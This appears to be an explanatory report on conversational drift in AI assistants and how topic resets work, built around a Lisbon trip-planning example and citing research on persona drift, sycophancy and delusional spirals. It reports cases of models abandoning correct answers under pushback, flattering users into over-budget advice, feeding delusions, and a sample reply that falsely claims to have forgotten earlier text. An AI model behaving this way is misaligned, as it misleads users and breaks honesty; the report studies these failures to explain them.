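# Topic resets and recovery from drift in conversations with AI assistants

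## What drift and topic resets are

Drift is a change in how an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude behaves as a conversation goes on, away from what it would do without that history and against the wishes of the user or the developer. The assistant may keep solving a problem the user never had, agree to something false, or settle into a character. A topic reset is the user's attempt to end the drift by asking the assistant to drop the current subject, stance, role or tone. People often make such requests ("never mind that, back to the email"), but they may not have the effect they would have between two people, because of the way chat software works.

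Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan five days and four nights in Lisbon for two people, who have already bought their flights and have €1,500 for everything else. The assistant suggests a neighbourhood, a day trip and a mid-priced hotel. The user jokes that the assistant sounds like an old sea captain. The assistant starts playing the captain, and the user plays along. By the tenth message, the assistant is "the Captain", the user is "the finest navigator ever to leave port", and the Captain has said that only a hotel at €260 a night is worthy of such a person. Then the user writes, "Okay, enough of the captain. Just give me a plain budget for the trip."

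### How a chat works

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model normally keeps no record of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". The user sees a continuous conversation because software keeps the transcript and resends it each time with the new message at the end.

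A model's context is all the text it reads when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each turn's input includes the whole earlier conversation plus the current message, and that the reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. So when the Lisbon user asks for a plain budget, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then ten messages, most of them about captains and navigators, and then the short budget request. Saying "Forget that" adds a sentence to the context without removing any of the earlier text. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) makes the same point about users who push a false claim and then withdraw it, since the claim stays in the context, followed by the withdrawal.

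Earlier turns still affect the reply even when a provider stores the conversation on its own servers and the developer sends only the new message. OpenAI still bills for every earlier token in the chain in that case. Caching lets a provider reuse work it has already done on the earlier text, which makes that text cheaper, but the text stays in the context.

The real exceptions occur when the context window runs short of space. Its maximum size is up to a million tokens on Anthropic's current models, and when a conversation nears the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace a long stretch of history with a summary, which is called compaction. Neither depends much on what the user wants to leave behind. In the Lisbon chat, dropping the oldest messages first would remove the €1,500 limit before it removed the Captain.

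The model works from a transcript, so who wrote it also makes no technical difference. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude and that developers can supply synthetic ones. Researchers do this in prefilled tests, where a model must continue a conversation after a person or another model has written the earlier assistant turns.

### Four kinds of drift

The least dramatic kind of drift is a persistent misreading of the task. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The assistant adds root causes, but the memo still reads like a pitch to the board. According to Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs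 Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a model gets into this position by filling in missing details with assumptions, offering a complete answer too early, and then relying on that answer as new details arrive. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses a related term, contextual inertia, for a model's tendency to keep to its earlier answers even after the user has corrected them.

A model can agree with a false claim after one objection from the user or after several. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user replies that this is completely false, and the model apologises and offers Edinburgh. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation in which a model corrects the belief that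 swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps, maintains the correction through three rounds of pushback, and then gives in. Both are cases of sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines as aligning a response with the user's stated or inferred beliefs even when those are illogical or wrong. The word also covers flattery at the expense of good judgement, such as recommending a €260 hotel to somebody who cannot afford it.

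The Captain is a changed persona. Developers train a model to play the character of a helpful assistant, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona drift" for cases where the model slips out of that character and behaves in ways untypical of it. Tone can also change without a new character appearing. In an example from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a summarizer gradually loses the tone the user asked for. The paper distinguishes "context drift", the loss or corruption of relevant information, from "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. The Lisbon chat has some of each, since the advice has gradually dropped the spending limit and turned to flattery.

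Other exchanges escalate emotionally or into delusion. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, summarize the logs of one user who discussed the drug DMT, psychiatric misdiagnoses and supposed discoveries in physics with a chatbot, and who went on to try to found a church and to write as a prophet. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), such spirals often involve conspiratorial thinking, claims that the AI has become sentient, a belief that the conversations have divine significance, or romance between user and chatbot. Unlike in other kinds of drift, the user's messages escalate too. Such a user may not want a reset, and the developer may be the only one who objects to where the conversation has gone.

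Not every change in behaviour is drift. If a user asks the assistant to talk like a sea captain and it does, there is nothing to recover from. In the Lisbon chat, the user welcomed the Captain's voice for several messages, and it became unwanted only when the user said so. But the hotel recommendation the assistant made in that voice was bad advice from the start.

### From a change of subject to a new chat

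Methods of attempting a reset differ in how much of the old conversation the model still reads. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Reset | In the Lisbon chat | What the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Change of subject | The user asks, "What would all this cost?" | The whole history, then the question |
| Explicit request to start over | The user writes, "Enough of the captain. Just a plain budget." | The whole history, then the request |
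| System-level instruction | The developer's software adds, "Answer as a plain travel assistant." | The whole history, with an instruction that outranks the user's messages |
| Summary | Software replaces the ten messages with "Two people, Lisbon, four nights, €1,500 without flights" | The summary, then the request |
| Deletion of turns | The user or the software removes everything from the captain joke onward | The opening exchange, then the request |
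| New chat | The user opens an empty chat and types the request and the facts again | The request, the facts and possibly stored memory |

A change of subject, a request to start over and a system-level instruction are verbal resets, which add text but leave the earlier turns in place. Summarizing, deleting and starting a new chat are context edits, which change what the model reads. Shnaidman divides recovery methods in much the same way, and verbal resets often fall short in those experiments.

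A user can make an explicit request by telling the model to ignore an earlier preference, or by retracting it ("I was wrong earlier"), which also gives the model a reason. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested a very blunt instruction, "Forget all the previous updates", on models that had to report only the latest value of something.

Users usually can't give the system-level instruction themselves, because it belongs to the operator, the business or developer running the application. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how an operator can insert one partway through a chat. The new instruction takes precedence over earlier system instructions and any conflicting user messages, but the Captain's speeches stay in the transcript unaltered. Claude's training also makes it resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so Anthropic advises operators to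 state what has changed and not to write things like "ignore what the user said".

How well a summary works depends almost entirely on what it includes. "Two people, four nights, €1,500" would serve the Lisbon user well. "The user enjoys the captain persona and prefers luxury hotels" would preserve the drift and drop the jokes that showed it was a game. Lin and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, that a summary can keep what somebody said but omit whether it was tentative or already contradicted. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide, since a careful summary may well work better than a deletion that leaves in the message about the hotel.

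Even a new chat may not start empty. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources that can shape a reply, and warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, and its entries also outlast the conversation they came from, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If the assistant has stored "likes to travel in style", it can suggest the expensive hotel again in a conversation that never mentions a captain. Even a temporary chat can draw on existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

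Users sometimes carry the old state over on purpose. Moore and colleagues describe a user who had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations.

An empty chat can also contain too little. Without the €1,500 limit, the assistant would have to guess at a budget for Lisbon. The useful comparison is with a clean context, which holds the current request and the facts it needs but none of the history that caused the drift.

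### Noticing, acknowledging and letting go

When the Lisbon user asks for a plain budget, an assistant can succeed or fail at three different things, and people often mistake success at one for success at all three.

An assistant can notice that the user has moved on to a new topic. Researchers treat this as a separate task called topic shift detection. *Beyond Continuity* (2026), following a 2021 definition by Xie and colleagues, defines the task as deciding whether the user's current message changes the topic from the previous turns. The task only requires a yes or no, so a system could get it right every time and still respond poorly to the new request.

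The model can acknowledge the change by saying "Of course, no more captain!", but this shows only that it has produced a suitable sentence. Alnasser and colleagues make a similar distinction for disagreements about facts, where a model can apologise and repeat the same answer, or change its answer without apologising.

The assistant can also behave as if the discarded material were gone, which is what the user was asking for. Lin and colleagues look for leftovers of an abandoned interpretation in the wording, meaning and structure of the final answer. In the Lisbon budget, a stray "aye" would be a leftover in the wording, and costs arranged by "legs of the voyage" would be one in the structure. The Captain's hotel would be a leftover in the meaning. Four nights there at €260 come to €1,040, which leaves two people €460 for five days of food, transport and tickets. A budget could still include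 that hotel even if it were written in a plain style, added up correctly and stayed under €1,500. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) uses the term "topic bleed" for a cruder version of the problem in spoken assistants, where the user interrupts with a new question and the assistant carries on about the old one.

The model has to let go selectively, since the user wants to drop the Captain and keep the dates. This makes the reset hard to judge from a single reply, because the model might have proposed an expensive hotel even without the earlier turns. To find out, one can give the same model the same request in a clean context. Its response there is its baseline. Recovery means a return to that baseline after a reset, and residual influence is whatever effect the earlier turns still have. The baseline may itself be flawed. If the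 model leaves out museum tickets when it starts fresh, then a model that leaves them out after the reset has recovered, even though the budget is still incomplete.

### Changing the model itself

None of these resets changes the model's weights, the very large set of numbers inside the network that also affect its behaviour. Training changes the weights, but they stay fixed while people chat with the model. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In the second, called post-training, developers shape it into an assistant. Lu and colleagues write that post-training may include methods such as fine-tuning on selected conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

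In fine-tuning on examples, developers collect conversations that end in the kind of reply they want and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. To teach resets, they might include many chats like the Lisbon one, each ending in a realistic budget with an affordable hotel. A collection of only smooth conversations would give the model few examples of how to recover from a bad one.

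Preference training uses comparisons between two replies to the same conversation, such as a budget with the €260 hotel and one without it. A person or another model marks the better reply, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other. The result depends heavily on who judges and what they like. Judges who enjoy being called fine navigators will mark the flattering reply as better.

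In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a program, which could easily check that a budget adds up and stays below €1,500 but would have more trouble detecting a lingering tone. It can also come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which replies people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses a reward model, so it is also a form of preference training.

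## How an assistant should respond when a user redirects the conversation

Someone has to decide what a good reply to a reset looks like before a model can be trained to give one. For example, a person comparing two Lisbon budgets must decide whether the assistant should apologise for the Captain, keep to the €1,500 limit, or mention the expensive hotel at all. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these answer some of the questions.

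### What the developers have published

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's "Consider context carefully" section covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

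Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the section's main rules. The model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should weigh how useful the information is against the chance that it is out of date, misunderstood or meant for a different audience. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, or let a preference it has only inferred outrank an explicit instruction from the same person. By these rules, the user's request for a plain budget outranks any guess that they enjoy being called a navigator.

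An earlier version of the Model Spec, from October 2025, dealt directly with changes of subject (OpenAI, 2025). It ranked instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A later instruction replaced an earlier one of the same rank if it contradicted it or made it irrelevant. The assistant's own earlier messages had no authority, so no one would have to follow the Captain's speech about the €260 hotel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

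The 2025 version also has an example similar to the Lisbon chat, in which a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides a default against swearing. It seems to follow that the permission to swear ends when the user drops the pirate persona, since the user never asked for swearing separately.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's approach relies more on character and less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, the goals behind it, their unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. It compares Claude in a role-play to a good actor, who can change voice and manner while keeping the same underlying values. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something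 to their lives. Personas also have a firm limit. Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character, a rule Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

None of these rules determines which parts of a conversation a reset should clear and which it should keep. The rule about later instructions comes closest, but much of what a user wants to leave behind was never an instruction. The Lisbon user, for example, didn't tell the assistant to recommend an expensive hotel. "Two people, four nights" isn't an instruction either, but the assistant should keep it because the user would be annoyed to have to type it again.

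### What should lapse and what should remain

Facts from earlier in a conversation remain true after a reset, even if the reset cancels earlier instructions. This principle is a reasonable starting point for handling the five most common requests. The table applies it to the Lisbon chat, assuming the user also wrote during the game, "Your navigator has a bad knee, Captain, and can't manage steep hills."

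| Request | Example | What should lapse | What should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | "Help me write to my landlord." | The trip as a subject, the captain's voice | Language, preferred format, accessibility needs |
| Retracted claim | "I was wrong, the trams aren't free." | The claim, the assistant's agreement with it, any figure based on it | The rest of the plan |
| End to a role-play | "Enough of the captain." | The voice, the flattery, opinions given in character | The dates, the €1,500 limit, the bad knee |
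| Change of tone | "Can you be less jolly?" | The jolly tone | The task and the user's decisions so far |
| Full restart | "Forget all that and start over." | The plan, and the preferences and assumptions behind it | Accessibility needs, the developer's instructions, basic facts that the assistant restates |

The assistant should drop its own errors in every row. Even if a user asks only for a different tone, it shouldn't suggest the €260 hotel again, because that hotel was always over budget.

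A retraction can affect more than the sentence the user takes back. For example, if the assistant accepted the user's claim that the trams were free, it may have budgeted nothing for transport and spent the money on a better restaurant. Correcting only the line about trams would leave the restaurant in the plan. The assistant has to work out which later steps depended on the claim and redo them. The user may also be wrong to retract a claim. If the claim was true, the assistant should say so, since otherwise it is just agreeing with the user again. OpenAI updated its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

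The end of a role-play is harder to handle because people mix real facts into their games. Suppose a user playing an old sailor mentions a bad knee, then drops the role and asks where to stay on a trip. The knee may have been part of the character, or the user may really need to avoid hills. The assistant can mention it once: "I've kept to flatter areas because of your knee, but I can change that if it was part of the game." If it ignored the knee without saying so, the user might not find out until they were staying somewhere hilly.

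A user who asks to start over while planning a trip may want a different plan for the same trip, or may have changed their mind about the trip itself. The assistant can keep the basic facts and say which ones it has kept, for example "I'm still assuming two people, four nights and €1,500." The user can then correct any of them in a few words. The assistant should keep accessibility needs even after a full restart, because a user who needs replies that work with a screen reader will still need them for the new plan.

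### When it is unclear whether the subject has changed

Suppose that after discussing the budget for a trip to Lisbon, the user asks, "What about Porto?" They might want to add a day trip there, go there instead, or compare prices. Experiments later in this report measure how well models can tell a new topic from a refinement of the old one.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an assistant that could not easily tell a follow-up from a change of subject was to assume that the earlier context still mattered, if that was plausible, and to use common-sense cues such as the time between messages. A good argument for this is that the user can correct the assistant in one sentence if it wrongly keeps the €1,500 limit, but may not notice that it has wrongly dropped the limit until the prices look odd.

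But the same default can prolong a misreading. The assistant that thought the engineering memo was for the board would have treated each correction as a refinement of a board memo. It seems safer to apply the default to facts and constraints than to the assistant's own interpretation. In the Porto case, the assistant can assume that the user still has €1,500 without assuming that they still want to go to Lisbon.

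Under the current Model Spec, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Cornelißen gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. By that standard, an assistant that is only giving information doesn't need to ask what the user means by "What about Porto?" It can assume the user means a day trip and add a line about moving the whole holiday there. If it is about to cancel a hotel booking, it should ask first.

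### When the earlier conversation affects safety

A user might tell the assistant that they have been thinking about suicide, then write, "Let's talk about something else," and ask for help choosing a film.

The strongest case for simply complying rests on the user's autonomy and privacy. The user has decided what they want to discuss, and they don't have much control if a reset only works when the assistant approves of it. They may also know that a film will help more tonight than another conversation about how they feel. If the assistant keeps returning to those feelings, the user may regret having mentioned them and say nothing next time. Users also have a right to tell somebody something without it affecting everything that follows.

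The case for retaining the disclosure is that it can change the meaning of later questions. If the user goes on to ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, a model that had really set the disclosure aside would treat this as a routine question about medicines. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) takes this position. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret later requests in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and to respond by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or pointing the user towards support.

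These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the assistant can remember the disclosure without bringing it up. It can discuss films with interest, without giving a helpline number every few messages, and still answer the question about painkillers differently because of what the user disclosed. The disclosure would then affect only the few requests whose meaning it changes.

The response should also depend on how immediate the danger is. If the user has said that they have a plan and the means to carry it out tonight, then before turning to films, the assistant should ask whether they are safe right now, give them a way to reach emergency help, and encourage them to contact somebody who can be with them. If they have described thoughts that come and go, and the assistant has already responded with care, a brief acknowledgment is probably enough: "Of course. We can come back to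 it whenever you want." Then it should help with the film.

A defender of privacy could reply that silent retention is worse than open retention, because users can't object to what they don't know about. The current Model Spec partly addresses this fair objection. Cornelißen reports that the model must give full and accurate answers to questions about how it used context. When an earlier disclosure changes the answer, the assistant should also say so without being asked: "Because of what you told me earlier, I don't want to give you a number for that. Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" The user then knows why the reply is different and can respond to the reason.

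The second hard case involves harm to somebody else. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help a user who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but refuse one who asks how to reset their grandmother's password so they can steal her money. The second user gives the request and the motive in one message, but in a long conversation they may appear in separate messages. A user might say that they want to take their grandmother's money, write "Forget that, I was just angry", and ten minutes later ask how password resets work at her bank.

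The statement about the money was evidence about what the user might do, not an instruction, so the rule that later instructions replace earlier ones doesn't help here. The retraction is also evidence, and it may be sincere, since angry people talk about doing things they would never do. But the assistant can't check, and somebody who did mean to steal the money would probably write the same retraction. The answer also affects the grandmother, who has no say in the conversation. The assistant can reasonably refuse to help with her account while still helping the user with a cover letter or a recipe. Some innocent users will find this unfair, but it usually does them little harm because they can get help from the bank.

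OpenAI now carries some of this information from one conversation to another in notes it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI describes them as short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which at present means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory.

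In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and without them, which suggests that the notes rarely spoil everyday conversations. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note about a person's intentions is serious if it affects how the assistant treats them later. This is a good reason to keep the notes few and short-lived, but it doesn't seem enough to justify having none, given the harm that can result when the assistant misses a real warning.

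Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. In one example from the section on context, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Few people would disagree with that. An example about the film or the grandmother would be more useful to a model and to the people who judge its replies.

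### What the reply should say

Most resets are much less serious, and the assistant should usually just do what the user asked. For the Lisbon user, a good reply might be:

> For two people, without flights, I'd budget €480 for a mid-priced hotel (four nights at €120), €450 for food, €90 for local transport, and €200 for the day trip and tickets. That's €1,220, which leaves €280. The €260-a-night hotel I recommended earlier would bring the total to €1,780, so I've left it out.

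The prices are invented, but the reply does what the user needs. It uses plain language, follows the user's limit again, and ends by correcting a recommendation that the user might still act on. If they had already been looking at the expensive hotel, a budget that left it out without comment would not have warned them.

A bad reply might be:

> Aye, no more captain! I'm so sorry for getting carried away, and I've now completely forgotten all of that. For travellers with your taste, I'd put €1,040 towards the hotel and keep the remaining €460 for everything else.

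This reply acknowledges the reset warmly and gets the sums right, but it keeps the hotel and the flattery that led to it. Its claim to have forgotten is also false, because the captain's speeches are still in the context. According to Cornelißen, the current Model Spec forbids a model from claiming to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. The assistant could accurately say, "I'll leave the captain out from here."

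It is useful for an assistant to announce a change when the user can't tell from the answer what has changed. For example, after a full restart, the user needs to know which facts the assistant has kept. Users can notice a change of tone on their own, so announcing it only delays the answer.

Apologies should depend on what went wrong. The user asked the assistant to play the captain, so it has no reason to apologize for that, though it has reason to admit that the hotel was bad advice. If the user had booked a non-refundable room because of that advice, a short apology would be appropriate. A long apology makes the user read about the mistake again and may leave them feeling they should reassure the assistant. It also adds more text about the old subject to the context for the next reply.

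### When the assistant should suggest a change

Sometimes the assistant has good reason to propose a reset that the user hasn't asked for, most clearly when it has made a mistake. If the assistant, playing the Captain, has recommended a hotel that the user can't afford, it should say so before they book, whether or not they are tired of the game. It can do this without ending the game, for example by saying "Captain's confession: that hotel would sink your budget", as long as it then gives the real price.

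The harder question is how far the assistant should act on its own view of what the user would want. The current Model Spec, in a passage which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email they might regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This suggests that in a harmless role-play that has gone on for hours, the assistant might mention the time once and then carry on if the user wants to.

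Delusional spirals need a more active response, even if the user refuses a reset. The user can choose to keep talking, but the assistant doesn't have to keep agreeing. It can tell them plainly that it is an AI, withdraw its earlier statements that supported the delusion, and ask about sleep and about people they trust. It should take responsibility for its part by saying, for example, "I said earlier that your discovery was real. I had no good basis for that." This is more honest than a sudden change of manner, which could leave the user wondering what they had done wrong or looking for a hidden meaning.

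The assistant may also have a practical reason to suggest a new chat. If the user has asked twice for a plain budget and the captain keeps coming back, a third promise to drop the captain is unlikely to help. The assistant can offer a few lines for the user to paste into the new chat: two people, five days and four nights in Lisbon, flights already booked, €1,500 for everything else, no steep hills.

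## Why conversations drift: formal models and measurements inside the model

The reason the assistant drifted partly determines whether one sentence can remove the captain from the Lisbon chat. Researchers explain drift in three broad ways, which lead to different expectations about whether a reset will work.

On the accumulation account, every turn adds some influence, and the total determines how the model behaves. A reset then has to outweigh the influence of all the earlier turns, so the same reset might work after two messages about captains and fail after ten.

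On the stable-level account, drift grows for a few turns and then levels off, because something also pulls the model back. A reset reduces drift, but drift grows again if the rest of the conversation stays the same.

On the latest-message account, the model responds mostly to the user's latest message. A plain request for a budget should therefore get a plain answer almost at once, however long the game has lasted, and "Aye aye, Captain!" could bring the game back just as quickly.

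### How the influence of many turns adds up

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. If the context contains several answers in a captain's voice, the next answer is likely to have that voice too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a gradual change in the probability that the model will adopt a character. That probability may start high or low, and each example counts as evidence that changes it.

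The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, because separate pieces of evidence add up. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance.

Suppose that before the game, the log-odds of the assistant answering as the Captain are −3, a probability of about 5%. Each exchange in character adds 0.8. After ten exchanges the log-odds are −3 + 8 = 5, a probability above 99%. Then the user writes, "Enough of the captain." Suppose this subtracts 3, which divides the odds by about 20. The log-odds fall to 2, and the assistant still answers as the Captain 88% of the time. After only four exchanges, the same sentence would have lowered the log-odds from 0.2 to −2.8, and the assistant would have answered as the Captain 6% of the time.

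These numbers are invented, and in practice later examples count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues use this formula:

log-odds = *b* + *γN*¹⁻ᵅ + *am*

Here *b* is the initial leaning, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* sets how much they count. The exponent contains *α*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each example add less than the one before. If *α* is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence. A very long conversation would therefore be harder to reset than a short one, but not in proportion to its length. The last term, *am*, is the effect of steering, which adds a fixed quantity of strength *m* to the numbers inside the network while it runs.

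To test the formula, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked it a new question. As the number of answers grew, the model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled out near its maximum. On cases not used for fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples.

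All the examples in those persona tests pointed the same way, so the tests don't show how strongly a reset counteracts a persona. In the general form of the formula, one example against the persona cancels one example for it, so a reset that counted as a single example would fall far short of offsetting ten turns. But "Enough of the captain" is an instruction, and developers train assistants to follow instructions, so it probably counts for much more than one example. Under the accumulation account, the reset fails only if the instruction doesn't outweigh the earlier examples.

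*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) models a system's beliefs about its user as a similar running total. Each turn adds evidence, multiplied by a weight that controls how much that turn can change the stored belief. Repeated weak hints can then overturn a well-founded belief even if the user's preferences never changed. In the Lisbon chat, a series of jokes about the navigator's refined tastes could gradually lower the assistant's estimate of how much the €1,500 limit matters. Setting the weight to zero would prevent this, but the assistant would also ignore real changes in the user's preferences.

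Evidence from freer conversations gives the accumulation account mixed support. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other. After ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 had shifted its stated position in 54.7% of cases. The researchers also varied the length of conversations in which one model tried to persuade another. The models' stated positions shifted early and then settled, but their actions kept changing as the conversations went on. If resets work the same way, an assistant might return to its original opinion when asked and still act on the new one.

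An older explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each given a persona by its system prompt. The copies drifted significantly within eight rounds and began to adopt each other's personas. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the researchers tracked one component of the attention mechanism and found that the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from turn to turn. They suggested that the prompt has less influence as other text competes with it. Their remedy, split-softmax, artificially raises that share, for example from 4% to 20%, but repeating the system prompt worked better in later turns.

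Fading attention could explain why a model stops following instructions from the start of a chat. It is a weaker explanation for failed resets, because a reset is the newest text in the context and should get plenty of attention at first. Li and colleagues showed that attention and adherence to the persona fell together, but not that one caused the other. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes attention decay as a hypothesised contributor to drift and adds that sycophancy may make the problem worse.

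### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift doesn't keep growing. To measure it, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens with those from a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation along with the user's original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and rises as they differ. They write the divergence at turn *t* as *D*ₜ and describe how it changes:

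*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

The term *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) is the systematic change in drift from one turn to the next, which depends on how far the model has already drifted. It can be positive when drift is low and negative when drift is high. The term *η*ₜ is random variation within fixed limits, and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a corrective step such as a reminder of the goal. Drift settles where these changes cancel out on average.

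As an example without random variation, let *g*(*D*) = 3 − 0.5*D*. The next turn adds 3 when *D* = 0 and nothing when *D* = 6, so drift settles at 6. Suppose a reminder after turn 4 subtracts 2.

| Turn | No reminder | One reminder | A reminder after every turn from turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 5.81 | 4.81 | 2.81 |
| 7 | 5.91 | 5.41 | 2.41 |
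| 8 | 5.95 | 5.70 | 2.20 |

A single reminder helps immediately, but most of the benefit is gone three turns later. Repeated reminders move the settling point from 6 to 2. If the Captain works like this, a user who gives one reminder may get one plain budget and then hear "aye" again when they ask about trams.

Dongre and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions pushed them to be more conversational or to add personal anecdotes. The other used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights, in which the tested model played a customer with a fixed goal. In both, divergence stayed within a limited range and did not keep rising.

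In the customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in three open models. Another model judging the replies scored them about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. Drift sometimes resumed after a reminder, as in the table.

The fitted equations give good reason to doubt the explanation, even though the levelling off seems real. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders in the rewriting task, the fit is roughly *D*ₜ₊₁ = 15.5 − 0.05*D*ₜ. The next value is about 15 whether the current one is 10 or 20. Random numbers scattered around 15 would give the same result, so the fit is little evidence of a gradual pull back. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the fitted line implies that the settling point is unstable, with each departure from it followed by a larger one in the opposite direction. Eight turns are too few to fit such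 a line reliably.

The paper says reminders consistently lower the settling point, but its estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with them. The paper also gives a second set of average divergences, more than ten times smaller than the main ones, without explaining the difference. Its formal bound on how far drift can stray from the settling point eventually becomes negative when reminders are stronger than the random variation, although a distance cannot be negative. Dongre and colleagues call the bound illustrative. The experiments support the claim that reminders often help, but they don't show how long a reminder's effect lasts.

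Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, offer separate evidence of levelling off. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations started in a shared region and ended in a region characteristic of that model, even when the copies were not assigned sides. When different models debated, each could pull the other towards its usual endpoint, and some models moved much more easily than others.

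No humans took part in those debates, and people may change the subject more often than models do. Levelling off also only means that a conversation has stopped changing, and it can settle into something strange that the user might not want. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards symbolic messages with very few words.

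### Measuring the assistant character

These studies measure drift from the text models write or from their output probabilities. Lu and colleagues instead examined activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes each token. Each list can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where moving in a certain direction may correspond to a change in tone or character.

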